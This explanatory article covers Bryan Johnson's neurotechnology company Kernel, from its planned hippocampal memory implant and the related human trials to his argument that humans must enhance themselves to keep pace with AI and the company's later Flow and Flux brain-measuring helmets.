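# Bryan Johnson and Kernel on neurotechnology as a way for humans to keep pace with AI

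## Bryan Johnson, the founding of Kernel and its planned brain implant

Bryan Johnson is an American entrepreneur who founded the neurotechnology company Kernel in 2016. He wanted to improve human intelligence so that people could keep pace with artificial intelligence (AI). Kernel's first project was a brain implant for patients with memory loss, which Johnson hoped to extend to healthy people. The company later turned to helmets that measure brain activity from outside the skull. Johnson's response to AI also shifted towards a philosophy of survival he calls "Don't Die".

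Johnson made his fortune in online payments. PayPal bought his company Braintree, which by then included the payment app Venmo, for $800 million in 2013, according to the Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Bryan Johnson*. According to OS Fund's profile of its founder, also titled *Bryan Johnson*, he put $100 million into starting the investment firm in 2014. It backs scientists who engineer molecules, organisms and other complex systems. He founded Kernel in 2016 and invested another $100 million in it, according to the same profile.

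A neural interface, also called a brain-computer or brain-machine interface, is a device that records brain activity, alters it, or does both. Recording is often called reading, and altering, for example with small electrical pulses, is called writing. Implanted interfaces place electrodes in or on the brain, where they can detect the firing of single nerve cells, but they require surgery. Non-invasive interfaces work from outside the skull and capture less detail. For example, Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that electrodes inside the head can detect fast electrical activity that marks successful memory formation, but recordings from the scalp cannot do so reliably.

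### A chip for patients first

Johnson first spoke publicly about Kernel in August 2016, in a Washington Post interview that the South African news site IOL reprinted. After selling Braintree, he had hired a team of neuroscientists to search existing research for the basis of a brain company. They chose the work of Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California (USC) who had spent more than two decades on a neuroprosthesis, an implant that replaces or assists a function of the brain. Kernel planned to turn it into a tiny chip for people with memory damage from strokes, Alzheimer's disease or concussions. The team hoped the chip would eventually improve intelligence and memory in general.

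The project was still at an early stage ten months after Johnson's first call to Berger. The team was sketching prototypes and running tests with epilepsy patients in hospitals. These patients had to stay connected to a computer, so a clinical trial would have to wait for a portable device. Johnson expected a prototype to take several years, according to ICT&health's *Neural chip can help people fight neurological afflictions* (2016).

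By late August 2016, Kernel's website carried the same two-stage plan. The company promised to start with patients who had cognitive disorders, and it labeled its longer-term aim "human intelligence (HI)", a deliberate counterpart to AI. Machines could help, but Kernel wanted a future in which "we humans maintain and expand our authorial power". It seems to have meant that people should keep deciding what happens, with machines as collaborators, though a memory chip would not obviously ensure that. In September, Kernel listed Berger as chief science officer, with five scientific advisers: Richard Andersen of Caltech, Ed Boyden of MIT, David Eagleman of Stanford, Charles Liu of USC's medical school and the geneticist Craig Venter.

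In October 2016 Johnson announced his $100 million investment. A few days later he told the Neurotech Leaders Forum, an industry meeting, that he had started Kernel "with the specific intent of advancing human intelligence", according to the trade newsletter Neurotech Reports. He added that the tools for treating brain disease "may also enable us to enhance our brains". The whole plan depended on moving from treatment to enhancement, and Berger's device was the first test case.

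### How Berger's prosthesis works

The device targets the hippocampus, a region deep in the brain that is central to forming new memories. When a person takes in something new, neurons in a sub-region called CA3 fire first and trigger a pattern of firing in another sub-region, CA1, which is the output of the circuit. If damage disrupts the signaling from CA3 to CA1, the memory forms badly or not at all. Berger proposed using electronics to perform that step.

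In the first stage, electrodes record the firing of neurons in both sub-regions while the person does a memory task, and the researchers keep the trials that the person got right. They use these trials to fit a multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model, which predicts when each CA1 neuron should fire from the activity of many CA3 neurons. *Memory Prosthesis*, a 2019 review, describes the version that Berger's group used in rats. For each output neuron, the model combines the effect of incoming spikes, the after-effect of the neuron's own last spike, and random noise, and it predicts a new spike when the resulting potential crosses a threshold. In the last stage, the person does the task again while the model receives live CA3 activity and electrodes stimulate CA1 with the pattern the model predicts. This is called a closed loop because the device measures the brain and immediately uses the result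 to decide how to stimulate it.

The model has to match a pattern of firing, which doesn't require anyone to know what the pattern means. "A repairman doesn't need to understand music to fix your broken CD player," Berger said in Popular Science's *The Memory Hacker* (2007).

The 2019 review describes rats in which the researchers had chemically damaged the link between CA3 and CA1. The rats succeeded in more than 90% of trials of a memory task with the chip, compared with fewer than 50% without it. *Startup Aims To Commercialize a Brain Implant To Improve Memory*, an August 2016 post by the_newsbeagle on the technology forum Slashdot, also described improved recall in monkeys and reported that Kernel would fund human trials.

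### The human test of 2018 and its successors

Berger's long-standing collaborators at Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center in North Carolina ran the main test in people. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes their work with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Eight of them received the stimulation, according to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018).

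In the first task, patients saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, then a blank screen, and then had to pick out the image from four or five. In the second, they saw distinctive photographs and had to pick out each one from three pictures up to 75 minutes later. On some trials, the researchers stimulated CA1 with the model's pattern while the patient was taking in the image. Performance rose by 37% over baseline in the first task and by 35% in the second. Random stimulation, used as a control, did not help, so the benefit seems to have depended on the pattern.

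That is evidence for the method, though it comes from a small group and a narrow task. The patients had epilepsy, which often damages memory, and the stimulation supplemented their own CA1 activity without replacing it, as DARPA's *Progress in Quest to Develop a Human Memory Prosthesis* (2018) explains. The model strengthened the signal that normally accompanies good encoding and did not contain particular memories. In the interview *Neural Prosthetic Improved Short Term Memory Coding and Recall*, Hampson wanted tests with other kinds of memory and other patients, and said the system needed further engineering before anyone could wear or carry it.

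Kernel had hoped to commercialise the academic project that produced the 2018 gains, but it does not appear to have contributed to them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the study through a programme it had launched in 2013, three years before Johnson founded Kernel. The paper lists its authors under universities and hospitals, with Berger under USC. The follow-up studies have a personal link to Kernel through their co-author Charles Liu, who was one of the company's five advisers in 2016.

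Results from the follow-ups are more mixed. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 25 epilepsy patients, sorted by history of head injury. Some received stimulation from the original model, others from a new one that decodes the category of an image, such as "animal" or "tool", and a few received both. The paper concluded that patients with earlier brain injuries benefited more, but the averages are less clear. Across both models, patients with a serious head injury rose from 70.6% correct without stimulation to 80.5% with it, while patients without any head injury rose from 70.6% to 81.1%. With the original model alone, the four uninjured patients gained far more than the five with serious injuries. The analysis also left out images of buildings, a category in which the new model's stimulation had always lowered performance,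 and this makes the overall figure look better.

Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) then tested the category model by itself in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. The original model needs usable input from CA3, which a badly damaged brain may not supply. The category model avoids this problem because researchers can compute a fixed pattern for a category such as "plant" or "vehicle" in advance. The study had 14 patients and five categories. Of 67 combinations of patient and category, 9 showed a significant improvement under the matching pattern and 5 a significant decline. Across all categories, three patients improved and four got worse. Each combination had only six or seven matching trials on average, and the researchers estimated the statistical power at about 10%, so the result for any single combination is weak evidence.

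In the 2024 data, five of the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain improved in at least one category, compared with none of the four patients with intact memory who received the same stimulation. The groups were tiny, and everyone in them had epilepsy. Still, the pattern is consistent with a device that repairs a weak signal but does little for a healthy one, which casts some doubt on Kernel's idea that a treatment for patients would grow into an upgrade for everybody.

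More recent work has concentrated on reading brain activity. In *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, She, Moore and colleagues (2025), including Berger, used a model to decode image categories from the firing of hippocampal cells. Dong Song, who built the models with Berger, still lists small-scale recording and stimulation, restricted tasks and simplified memory variables among the limits of the prosthesis. In *Decoding Naturalistic Episodic Memory with Artificial Intelligence and Brain‐Machine Interface*, Song (2026) leaves open whether writing a complex pattern into the hippocampus can produce a genuine experience of remembering. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a May 2026 review, describes memory implants as "still largely exploratory". Ten years after Kernel's launch, the product it first proposed remains a research project.

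### The Kendall purchase and Berger's exit

Kernel changed course within months. In February 2017, *Kernel Acquires KRS to Build Next-Generation Neural Interfaces* (Johnson, 2017) announced a deal with Kendall Research Systems (KRS), an MIT spin-off in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Despite the headline, the deal covered KRS's clinical development programme. KRS sold neuroscience research tools, and its founder, Christian Wentz, had also been quietly developing implants that could exchange large amounts of data with the human brain. Adam Marblestone, known for his work on large-scale brain mapping, became chief strategy officer, and Boyden moved from the advisory board to become senior scientific adviser.

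Johnson's stated first priority was now interfaces that capture "substantially more data" and are safe enough for clinical use. He complained that neurology had advanced through separate attempts, each testing one hypothesis, and he wanted a platform that would serve many diseases. His list included Parkinson's disease, depression and paralysis, and memory was now one item among several. He also assigned Marblestone to find "less invasive approaches", an early hint of the later move to helmets.

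The announcement introduced the people who would lead the company's science but did not mention Berger. That same month, Neurotech Reports described the work with Berger in the past tense, as one of Kernel's first collaborations. His role had therefore probably ended, or shrunk to very little, between September 2016 and February 2017. Johnson gave no reason in the post, but the new priorities suggest that he had come to want a general instrument for reading the brain rather than Berger's specific therapy for a single circuit.

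Human testing remained part of Kernel's public image, along with much larger hopes. In November 2017, InsideHook's *Can the Human Brain Be Hacked?* still described a "neuroprosthesis" that might one day help people learn faster, communicate by telepathy and mesh with AI programs.

### Scar tissue, surgery and the unknown code

The most concrete doubt was whether the electrodes would last. A proto.life profile of Johnson (2017) noted that scar tissue often builds up around electrodes and stops them working, and that it was unclear how his device would function. Berger said in Discover's *Using Computer Chips to Treat Memory Loss* that "the big showstopper" was making a lasting connection between chip and neurons, one that survives corrosion, scarring, and the movement and death of cells. The human studies could not test such a long-term connection, because doctors removed the electrodes once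 they had located the seizures. Johnson's answer, in the KRS announcement, was that within ten years neuroscience would clear hurdles that had held it back for a century, largely through better access to neural data. He was treating a durable interface as something money and engineering would deliver. In 2026 Mo and colleagues still list reliable recording over months to years as a design requirement.

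Surgery raises a separate problem. The volunteers in Berger's line of research already needed electrodes for their epilepsy, so taking part added little surgical risk. A healthy person who wants a better memory has no medical reason to accept brain surgery, and even in 2026 Mo and colleagues leave enhancement out of their review because there is no ethical consensus on it. Johnson conceded to The Washington Post that putting chips in people's heads to make them smarter sounded far-fetched, and said the sick would be the main beneficiaries. A small gain might let a person with dementia remember where the bathroom is. This is a good defence of an implant for patients, but it doesn't justify operating on healthy people.

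Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at Northwestern University, objected in the same article that rich technologists fund their own priorities while many people lack the means to use the brains they have. Johnson answered that he wanted a widely affordable device and that the printing press had also served a privileged few at first. The comparison shows that a technology's benefits can spread, but it gives no reason to expect this of a device that requires a neurosurgeon for each customer.

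The last difficulty was what Johnson called the neural code, the patterns of brain activity that carry thoughts and memories. He hoped to read and write this code. Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain implants could enhance memory and intelligence* (2016) reported his argument that once researchers had learned how a healthy brain functions, they should be able to mimic it. The method developed by Berger, his first chief scientist, did not require understanding the code. It copies what one circuit does when it works well, so it needs a recording of that activity. No such recording exists for intelligence beyond its normal level, so Johnson would have needed to understand the code to raise intelligence that far.

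## Johnson's argument that people must improve their minds to keep pace with AI

Johnson's plans for the brain rested on an argument about AI, which he made piece by piece in interviews and talks. He concluded that improving human cognition should be humanity's first priority, ahead of the climate, education or a trip to Mars. Between 2017 and 2019 he gave these reasons:

1. Intelligence is the most powerful resource there is. Johnson said so in April 2017, in proto.life's *It's On! The Race to Wire the Brain*.
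2. AI is improving much faster than people are. In that interview he compared the speed of AI with that of neuroscience, and wanted people to speed up their own improvement.
3. Every other problem starts in the mind. In 2019 he told The Jordan Harbinger Show, a podcast, that climate change was "a second-order problem of the mind", and that how people build AI also depends on how they think.
4. Species survive by adapting fast enough, and people adapt too slowly for the changes ahead. He credited the idea to Darwin on the 2019 podcast, and added that a brain interface could change a person far faster than gene editing could.

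These reasons are in tension. If a species' survival depends on how fast it adapts rather than how intelligent it is, as Johnson put it, then intelligence is perhaps not the most powerful resource after all. He could answer that humans adapt by using their intelligence. But species evolve through births and deaths over many generations, and nothing in Darwin's theory shows that individuals must remodel their brains within a lifetime.

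Johnson's idea that everything lies downstream of the brain also proves less than he wanted. In *Letter to My Younger Self*, an April 2018 talk, he recalled a series of dinners at which he asked 200 people what the world should start doing now to be thriving in 2050. Nobody mentioned the brain, which he called a blind spot. The guests may have named problems they knew how to work on. A cause that all problems share is the best place to start only if people can change it sooner than they could tackle the problems directly.

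Johnson supported his claim about speed better, with an economic argument. An investor with a million dollars can spend it on improving one person or on a team that builds software and hardware. Johnson said in the talk that he would choose the software every time. By his count, a person takes 33 years to reach a PhD, and eventually dies. He feared that soon nobody would have a financial reason to improve people.

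Johnson's fullest statement on AI is an interview in Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of conversations with AI researchers and entrepreneurs. There he described the line for AI as rising and the line for humans as flat. He granted that people now understand more difficult physics and mathematics than they did 500 years ago, but held that the species had stayed the same for thousands of years. He deliberately left out what people can do with their tools, and said in the 2018 talk that people wrongly think they are their phones. But a brain interface is also a tool. If it counts towards human ability, it is hard to see why writing, computers and AI assistants should not, and if they do, the human line is no longer flat.

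### The remark about 2027

In the April 2017 interview, Johnson worried that by 2027 machines might be "incredibly intelligent" and people less and less intelligent by comparison. At the end of 2026, he looks right about the machines. AI agents often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

In 2018 Johnson expected a sufficiently robust set of brain tools in 15 to 20 years, according to Ingham in *The Enhanced Future Brain*. He told Ford that neural interfaces would be as common as smartphones within 15 years. Those forecasts put the remedy somewhere between 2033 and 2038, at least six years after the date that had worried him.

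Johnson also named a later deadline about a year after founding Kernel, when he told Lawson in *Hacking the Brain with Bryan Johnson* that he could not picture humans being relevant in 2050 unless they had learned to read and write their neural code. His forecasts for the tools fit that date, but 2050 does not look like the right deadline given the pace of AI.

### AI as a partner

Johnson disliked warnings about AI. He thought that stories shape what engineers build, so stories about machines attacking us could help produce bad machines. He told proto.life that when Kennedy proposed going to the Moon, Kennedy did not warn that it might otherwise fly away. In Ford's book, Johnson called AI "the best thing since sliced bread" and said that humans had always been their own biggest threat.

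Yet he also made a frightening comparison. He told proto.life in 2017 that people do not negotiate with cows, dogs, chickens or pigs, because people are more intelligent and do what they want with them. He immediately added that he was not suggesting AI was coming to get anyone. Years later, by then known for his longevity regime, he was still comparing AI's possible power over people with people's power over animals, as Plant Based News' *AI May Be As Powerful And Dominant To Us* reported. The comparison is a reason to hurry only if being the less intelligent party is dangerous, and he told Ford outright that humans would go extinct if they did not enhance themselves.

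He could hold both views without contradiction because he thought the danger came from human weakness. People compete, plan badly and already have weapons that could destroy them, and he expected powerful new technology to make these problems worse. On that reading, he took a cheerful tone to motivate people, not because he expected AI to be harmless.

Johnson called the alternative co-evolution with AI, in which people and AI systems help each other improve. He said AI could run the routine parts of life, such as transport, clothing and health care, and leave the brain free for harder things. He told Ford that such matters fill 80% of the brain's day, but in the April 2018 talk he imagined handing over 47% of current cognition, so the figures seem to be illustrative. He said AI could also find ideas that people had missed, as when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, produced strong moves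 that human players had not found in thousands of years. The former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger had found this alarming, but Johnson thought it was the best thing in the world.

Johnson hoped a neural interface would turn the exchange into a closed loop, in which software feeds people information suited to their state of mind. According to Stanford Neuroscience's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, Elon Musk made a similar case for his company Neuralink, whose high-capacity connection to the brain was meant to let society keep pace with AI.

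AlphaGo is good evidence that people can learn from a machine that is better than they are at something. Players who study the program's moves get stronger. But the next version of the program also gets stronger, so AlphaGo doesn't show that people can keep pace with such a machine.

### The seven-step plan of 2018

By May 2018 Johnson had turned his concerns into a short plan for the future of humanity. He built it around future literacy, which he defined as the ability to forecast approximate milestones and create the capacity to reach them even when circumstances change. He estimated that less than 1% of people have it.

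Johnson explains his argument most clearly in his April talk, where he recalls a conversation in the desert with a Saudi prince who was describing his country's plans for 2030. Johnson asked the prince to imagine sending a robot to a distant dune. They could map the ground and program a route, but the sand would shift and the robot would get stuck, whereas a robot that made a new decision every second would arrive. Johnson argues that societies should likewise choose a rough destination and constantly correct their course.

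Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist who had been Johnson's neighbour when Johnson was a depressed young Mormon, went through the plan step by step in *My Biases on Bryan Johnson's Plan to Save Humanity* (2018). He first objected that the definition, an ability to set and reach goals in changing circumstances, describes intelligence in general, which nearly everyone has to some degree. He is right that it is too broad to pick out 1% of humanity. The robot suggests a narrower and more useful definition, the ability to check a plan often and change it quickly.

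| Step | What Johnson proposed | How Cannon responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-reflect | Admit that human judgement is full of bias, a danger he compared to a giant asteroid heading for Earth | Bias comes with having a point of view, and love is a bias too. People should reconcile their biases, since removing them all would remove the person |
| 2. Improve ourselves | Raise cognition by orders of magnitude, which meditation, education and therapy cannot do | Agreed on the need, but doubted that perfect logic is possible or even meaningful |
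| 3. Change economic incentives | Reward companies for improving people, and let people own the data about themselves | Supported data ownership. Someone who needs better judgement may be unable to tell a real improvement from a manipulative one |
| 4. Accept change | Treat AI as here to stay and co-evolve with it | Strongly agreed, and saw human extinction as the alternative |
| 5. Build a global biological immune system | Protect living things much as security software and engineers protect the internet | Agreed |
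| 6. Focus on the right things | Put effort into the threats that ordinary innovation will not solve | Lesser problems still need some work, and planning only for the long term can end in paralysis |
| 7. Update our OS | Replace old belief systems with ones that help billions of people cooperate | Religions hold people through shared art and feeling more than through beliefs, so the new should build on the old |

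The April talk also listed seven priorities, but the list was slightly different. It included future literacy as a separate priority, omitted the biological immune system, and put radical improvement of the mind last, as the most important.

Cannon's sharpest point is about money. One of Johnson's ways to create an incentive for improving people was to improve people faster. Cannon accepted that this could become a virtuous circle once it was running, but did not see how it would start. Johnson's proposal on data is more practical. He complained in the talk that Facebook extracts value from people as if they were oil wells, when it should treat them like property that an owner improves. Under his proposal, people would own their data and could use it to improve their thinking, earn more and buy better tools. Johnson had no evidence that the data would improve anybody's thinking.

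Johnson and Cannon hardly disagreed about AI. Cannon described himself as a fan of Kernel and wanted humans and machines to merge over time, so he does not test in his essay whether enhancement could keep people level with AI.

### How much time a better brain would buy

A simple calculation shows how hard it would be to keep pace with AI. Suppose AI ability doubles every d months, while human ability stays constant except for a one-time boost that multiplies it by k. AI would offset the boost after log2(k) doublings, which take d × log2(k) months.

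This is an illustration, because no single unit measures the ability of both people and machines. The closest thing to a measured value of d comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Completing tasks twice as long does not make a system twice as intelligent, but six months is close enough for the example.

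With a doubling time of six months (d = 6), doubling human ability would let people keep pace with AI for six more months. A tenfold gain would add about 20 months, and a thousandfold gain only five years. Johnson said in his April 2018 talk that human cognition stood at about 2 on a scale of 1 to 10 and ought to reach 10. If that means a fivefold gain, his whole programme would add 14 months. The 37% gain in the 2018 test of Berger's method would add less than three months, even if it applied to every mental ability. A shorter doubling time reduces all these figures. With d = 4, a tenfold gain would add 13 months.

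Johnson might object that he wanted to speed up human improvement, not only raise the level of human ability. If enhancement compounds, human ability could double every h months while AI ability doubles every d months. If h is 12 and d is 6, AI still pulls away, but the ratio of AI ability to human ability doubles every 12 months, instead of every six without enhancement. If h equals d, the ratio stays the same, and people catch up only if h is smaller than d.

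Keeping pace would require an enhancement that keeps improving about as fast as AI does. Co-evolution was supposed to provide this by using each advance in AI to build better tools for the brain. But a developer can copy improved software onto thousands of machines in a day, while a brain device has to go through safety trials and then reach people one at a time. Johnson's own comparison of investments, in which the software comes out ahead every time, also suggests that enhancement would not keep pace.

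### Slow thinking

A faster connection to a computer may not help much if thought is slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the Caltech researchers Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits per second (a bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice), while the senses take in roughly a billion. They expected that someone with a Neuralink implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would work just as well.

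This objection is stronger against Musk's version than against Johnson's. Johnson was less interested in bandwidth than in better judgement, which would help people make better use of ten bits per second. On the 2019 podcast, he imagined an interface that detects when a listener has made up their mind within a tenth of a second and stopped listening, or that warns someone who is about to fall for a familiar bias.

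But in that case the AI decides which warnings to give and when, and the person gains only as much as its advice is worth. To raise the speed or capacity of thought itself, Kernel would have had to write to the brain in ways that nobody had demonstrated. Johnson agreed with Ford that no one could intelligently speculate about downloading knowledge into a brain. He said Kernel was deliberately staying in "stealth mode", and in July 2019 Axios' *The tricky business of improving human brains* (2019) reported that details of its technology for enhancing intelligence "remain thin".

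### Control

Being more capable does not by itself let a person control an AI. Ford asked Johnson whether enhanced people would be better placed to control a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. Johnson didn't answer the question. Instead, he praised the philosopher Nick Bostrom for his careful work on the risks, criticised Musk for spreading fear, and said that people should be humbler about their cognitive limits.

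Johnson could have answered that more capable researchers might find better ways, and find them sooner, to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, which is the problem of alignment. That would be a real benefit, and even a few months could matter at the right time. But it would depend on researchers using the time for safety, and the same enhancement would be available to people who wanted to build more powerful AI faster. Johnson's comparison with animals is also discouraging, because a cow twice as clever as the rest of its herd would still be under human control.

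Johnson hoped that enhancement would change both what people want and how well they think. He told Ford that "intelligence" was too limiting a word, and that people might come to live in harmony instead of competing. Ford replied that some customers would want the extra speed and intelligence without the better morals. Johnson responded that humans are in too dangerous a position to assume they can choose whatever ethics they like, and that new self-regulating communities could oversee the technology as well as governments could.

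He also planned to make people want enhancement by attaching status, respect and wealth to it. In Ford's book, he blamed nearly the same motives for the harm done by social media. His plan would therefore have relied, at least at the start, on the human competitiveness that enhancement was meant to cure.

An interface might even reduce people's control over themselves. When the neuroscientist Christof Koch called for a crash programme of brain implants, Scientific American's *Do We Need Brain Implants to Keep Up with Robots?* objected that criminals can already hack phones and laptops. Johnson took this risk seriously. He suggested to Ingham that something like a blockchain could lock neural data until its owner gave permission, and told Ford that designers should assume governments would want to get into people's brains. However, controlling who can read the data solves only part of the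 problem if the device can also write to the brain.

### Unequal access

Ford doubted that enhancement would help with jobs. He argued that specialised machines would take over routine work however clever the workers became. People also start from different levels, so a general boost might still leave many below the standard employers want. The rich, he added, would get the technology first and would probably keep getting the better models. Johnson had dismissed a universal basic income as "waving the white flag", but he did not directly answer the point about routine work.

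Johnson had several replies to concerns about inequality. He told proto.life that private boarding schools already enhance the minds of children whose parents can pay, though he admitted that a brain device could be a more powerful source of inequality. When the interviewer asked what he was doing to make such a device available to billions of people, he said he could not share details yet. He told Ingham that the tools would spread the way smartphones had.

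Johnson's main answer to Ford was that enhancement is a necessity, and that people who worry about fairness first are treating it as a luxury. Ford asked whether this meant enhancing a small group to solve the world's problems and leaving equality for later. Johnson said no; he wanted to enhance everybody at the same time. He accepted that this put a burden on developing the technology. But if enhancement is necessary for survival, access matters more, because those who go without it lack something they need to survive.

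The doubling of AI ability also weakens the comparison with smartphones. If most people had to wait five years for a device to become affordable, and AI ability doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold while they waited. The early buyers would not have kept up with AI either, but they would have had a five-year head start over everyone else.

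## Kernel's turn from implants to helmets that measure the brain

By mid-2018, when Johnson was arguing in public that people had to co-evolve with AI, Kernel had already abandoned implants and was building helmets. Newsio's *Kernel Helmet That Is Claimed to Read Human Mind Starts Shipping*, a reprint of a 2021 Bloomberg feature, gives two reasons for the switch. The body tends to degrade an implant's signals over time or reject the device, and the surgery seemed unlikely to go mainstream.

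Johnson gave a fuller account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021. He and Elon Musk had talked about working together before Musk started Neuralink, and Johnson changed course a little less than a year later. He had met people who had spent their careers on implants for blindness and epilepsy. They had expected their work to take about seven years and $100 million, but it took 15 years and several times the money. "I really didn't want to build invasive technology," Johnson said, but at first nothing else had looked possible. He set up an internal team to look for alternatives, then made what he called a "bet the company move" on the result. According to Neurotech Reports' *Neurotech for the Rest of Us*, he told the Neurotech Leaders Forum in November 2020 that this was his "largest opinion change", four years after presenting his original plan there.

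Kernel's engineers compared several ways of measuring the brain from outside. In *Tackling TD-fNIRS Head On*, chief technology officer Ryan Field told Lespade (2022) that they chose a light-based method for its mix of scalability, wearability, and resolution in time and space. He wanted a device that anyone could use.

The helmet avoided the objection to operating on healthy people. But Kernel also gave up writing to the brain, at least temporarily. Cannon (2020), in *Kernel Announces Neuroscience-as-a-Service (NaaS)*, noted that the company planned to begin with monitoring.

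### Flow and Flux

On 5 May 2020, Kernel announced two devices. Flow shines light into the head to track blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are active. Flux picks up the weak magnetic fields that neurons produce when they fire, a method called magnetoencephalography (MEG). Hospital MEG machines fill a room, but Kernel wanted to fit the sensors into a helmet.

Kernel first offered the technology as a service. Its staff would design a study with a customer, recruit volunteers, scan them and send back the results. Vance (2020), in *A Neuroscience Startup Uses Helmets to Measure Brain Activity*, suggested that a music service might use this to improve its product, or that a politician might use it to test a speech. Christof Koch, the neuroscientist who had called for a crash programme of brain implants, tried the machines. He said that most brain studies cover a handful of patients, but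 that with a helmet he could look at thousands.

Kernel also showed a program called Sound ID, which it said could identify the speech snippet a person was hearing with 100% accuracy after a few seconds. According to Vance's article, when the DJ Steve Aoki listened to his own songs, the program recognised which one was playing. This is impressive, but it is much easier than reading a thought, because software can look for a recording's rhythm in the brain's response, and nobody has a recording of a private thought to compare.

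Johnson told Fridman that the devices were like different ways of watching a film. Flow would show the whole screen, but with a blurred picture and muffled sound. Flux would show the whole film in high definition, and Neuralink's implant would show a small circle of the screen in even finer detail.

Kernel ended up with Flow, the device that gives a less detailed picture of brain activity. *Kernel Flux* (Pratt, Ledbetter and colleagues, 2021) described a version of Flux with 432 magnetic sensors covering the whole head. In January 2022, Kernel still planned to combine data from both devices, according to *Kernel Flow offers route to versatile brain imaging* (2022). By October 2026, however, Kernel's *The technology powering our systems* described only Flow, and the company's price list for researchers does not include Flux. The loss matters for Johnson's larger aim because Flux could follow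 brain activity from one millisecond to the next, and Newsio's article had predicted that it would be the better device for studying learning and the flow of information.

### How much Johnson invested

The $100 million that Johnson announced in 2016 seems to have been a pledge, although by April 2017 he was telling proto.life that he had invested it. Platt (2020), in *New Details Emerge on Neuralink and Kernel Efforts*, wrote that the figure "has been reported differently over time". Later in 2020, Kernel raised $53 million in its first round with outside investors and said Johnson had invested $54 million up to then.

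Those two sums add up to $107 million, the total that Built In's *Kernel Just Raised $53M to Read Your Mind, Literally* reported. Bloomberg's 2021 figure of about $110 million, half of it from Johnson, is the same total rounded up. Johnson also put some money into the 2020 round, so his share was slightly more than half, but still far below $100 million.

Johnson found the round hard to close. He told Fridman that he had spoken to 228 investors, who mostly wanted to know the "killer app", the one use that would make people buy the device. He did not have one, and did not want his staff to guess. When people in a meeting started suggesting uses, someone would call out "human intuition alert" and stop the discussion. Johnson expected good uses to appear once enough people had helmets to experiment with, as they had on the early internet. That is a reasonable way to launch a general instrument,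 but it means that Kernel, founded to raise human intelligence, was selling a device with no particular plan for doing so.

### How Flow measures the brain

Flow uses time-domain functional near-infrared spectroscopy (TD-fNIRS), which infers changes in blood oxygen from the travel times of light. Ban, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Flow*, describe the steps:

1. A laser sends a pulse of near-infrared light into the scalp. The pulse lasts less than 150 picoseconds (a picosecond is a trillionth of a second).
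2. Tissue scatters the light in all directions and absorbs some of it. A few photons come back out, and detectors on the scalp time them one by one.
3. Each detector collects arrival times for five milliseconds and sorts them into a histogram, which shows how many photons took how long.
4. Software estimates from the shape of the histogram how much light the tissue absorbed. It compares two wavelengths, 690 and 850 nanometres, to work out the change in blood oxygen.

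The timing helps because photons that return later have travelled further and are more likely to have reached the brain. Light covers about 0.21 millimetres per picosecond in tissue, so a photon that returns after 200 picoseconds has travelled about four centimetres and may have passed only through scalp and skull. One that returns after a nanosecond (1,000 picoseconds) has travelled about 21 centimetres, though it zigzagged and so did not go that deep. Simpler devices shine a steady light and record only how much returns, so they cannot separate early photons from late ones.

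The laser pulse and the electronics blur the photons' measured arrival times. In Flow the blur is about 300 picoseconds wide, in which time light travels about six centimetres. Cosan Lab's *Kernel Evaluation* explains that this makes it harder to pick out late photons directly. Researchers often use summary figures such as the average and variance of the travel times, which the blur affects less and which give late photons more weight than a simple count does.

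The second wavelength is necessary because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes colour when it takes up oxygen. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more strongly at 690 nanometres, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more strongly at 850. Write ΔO and ΔD for the changes in oxygenated and deoxygenated haemoglobin, and ΔA for the change in absorption at each wavelength. Then:

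ΔA(690) = a₁ΔO + b₁ΔD

ΔA(850) = a₂ΔO + b₂ΔD

The four constants are known from laboratory measurements of blood, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. If absorption falls at 690 nanometres and rises at 850, for example, the tissue has gained oxygenated blood and lost deoxygenated blood, which is the usual sign of an active brain region.

Each detector produces 200 histograms a second, but the helmet covers the whole head only about seven times a second because the lasers must fire in turn to avoid disturbing one another. The body adds a larger delay, since the local blood supply takes several seconds to respond after neurons become active. Faster sampling traces the slow blood response more smoothly and can even show the heartbeat, but it does not shorten the delay. Ban and colleagues filtered out everything faster than one cycle in ten seconds when they analysed their human data.

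### Tests of the helmet

Ban and colleagues, all at Kernel, tested Flow mainly on phantoms, objects that absorb and scatter light roughly as tissue does. They measured 12 solid phantoms and came within 6.1% of the expected absorption on average, and within 8.2% of the expected scattering. They also moved a small black cylinder through a tank of cloudy liquid, at depths from 6 to 30 millimetres. Photons that arrived late were the most sensitive to the cylinder at greater depths, as theory predicts.

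In a comparison with larger laboratory systems, Flow could count far more photons per second than two Italian systems. But its timing bins were much less even than those of three other systems, and the team had to correct for the unevenness.

The human test had two participants, a 28-year-old man without hair and a 38-year-old woman with medium brown hair. They tapped the fingers of one hand for about 18 seconds, rested, and repeated this ten times for each hand. Blood oxygen over the motor cortex, which controls movement, changed as expected, with left-hand tapping raising it on the right side of the brain. This confirms that Flow can detect a large, well-known effect, but two people are too few to show how well it works across the population. Ban and colleagues left testing on different hair and skin types for later.

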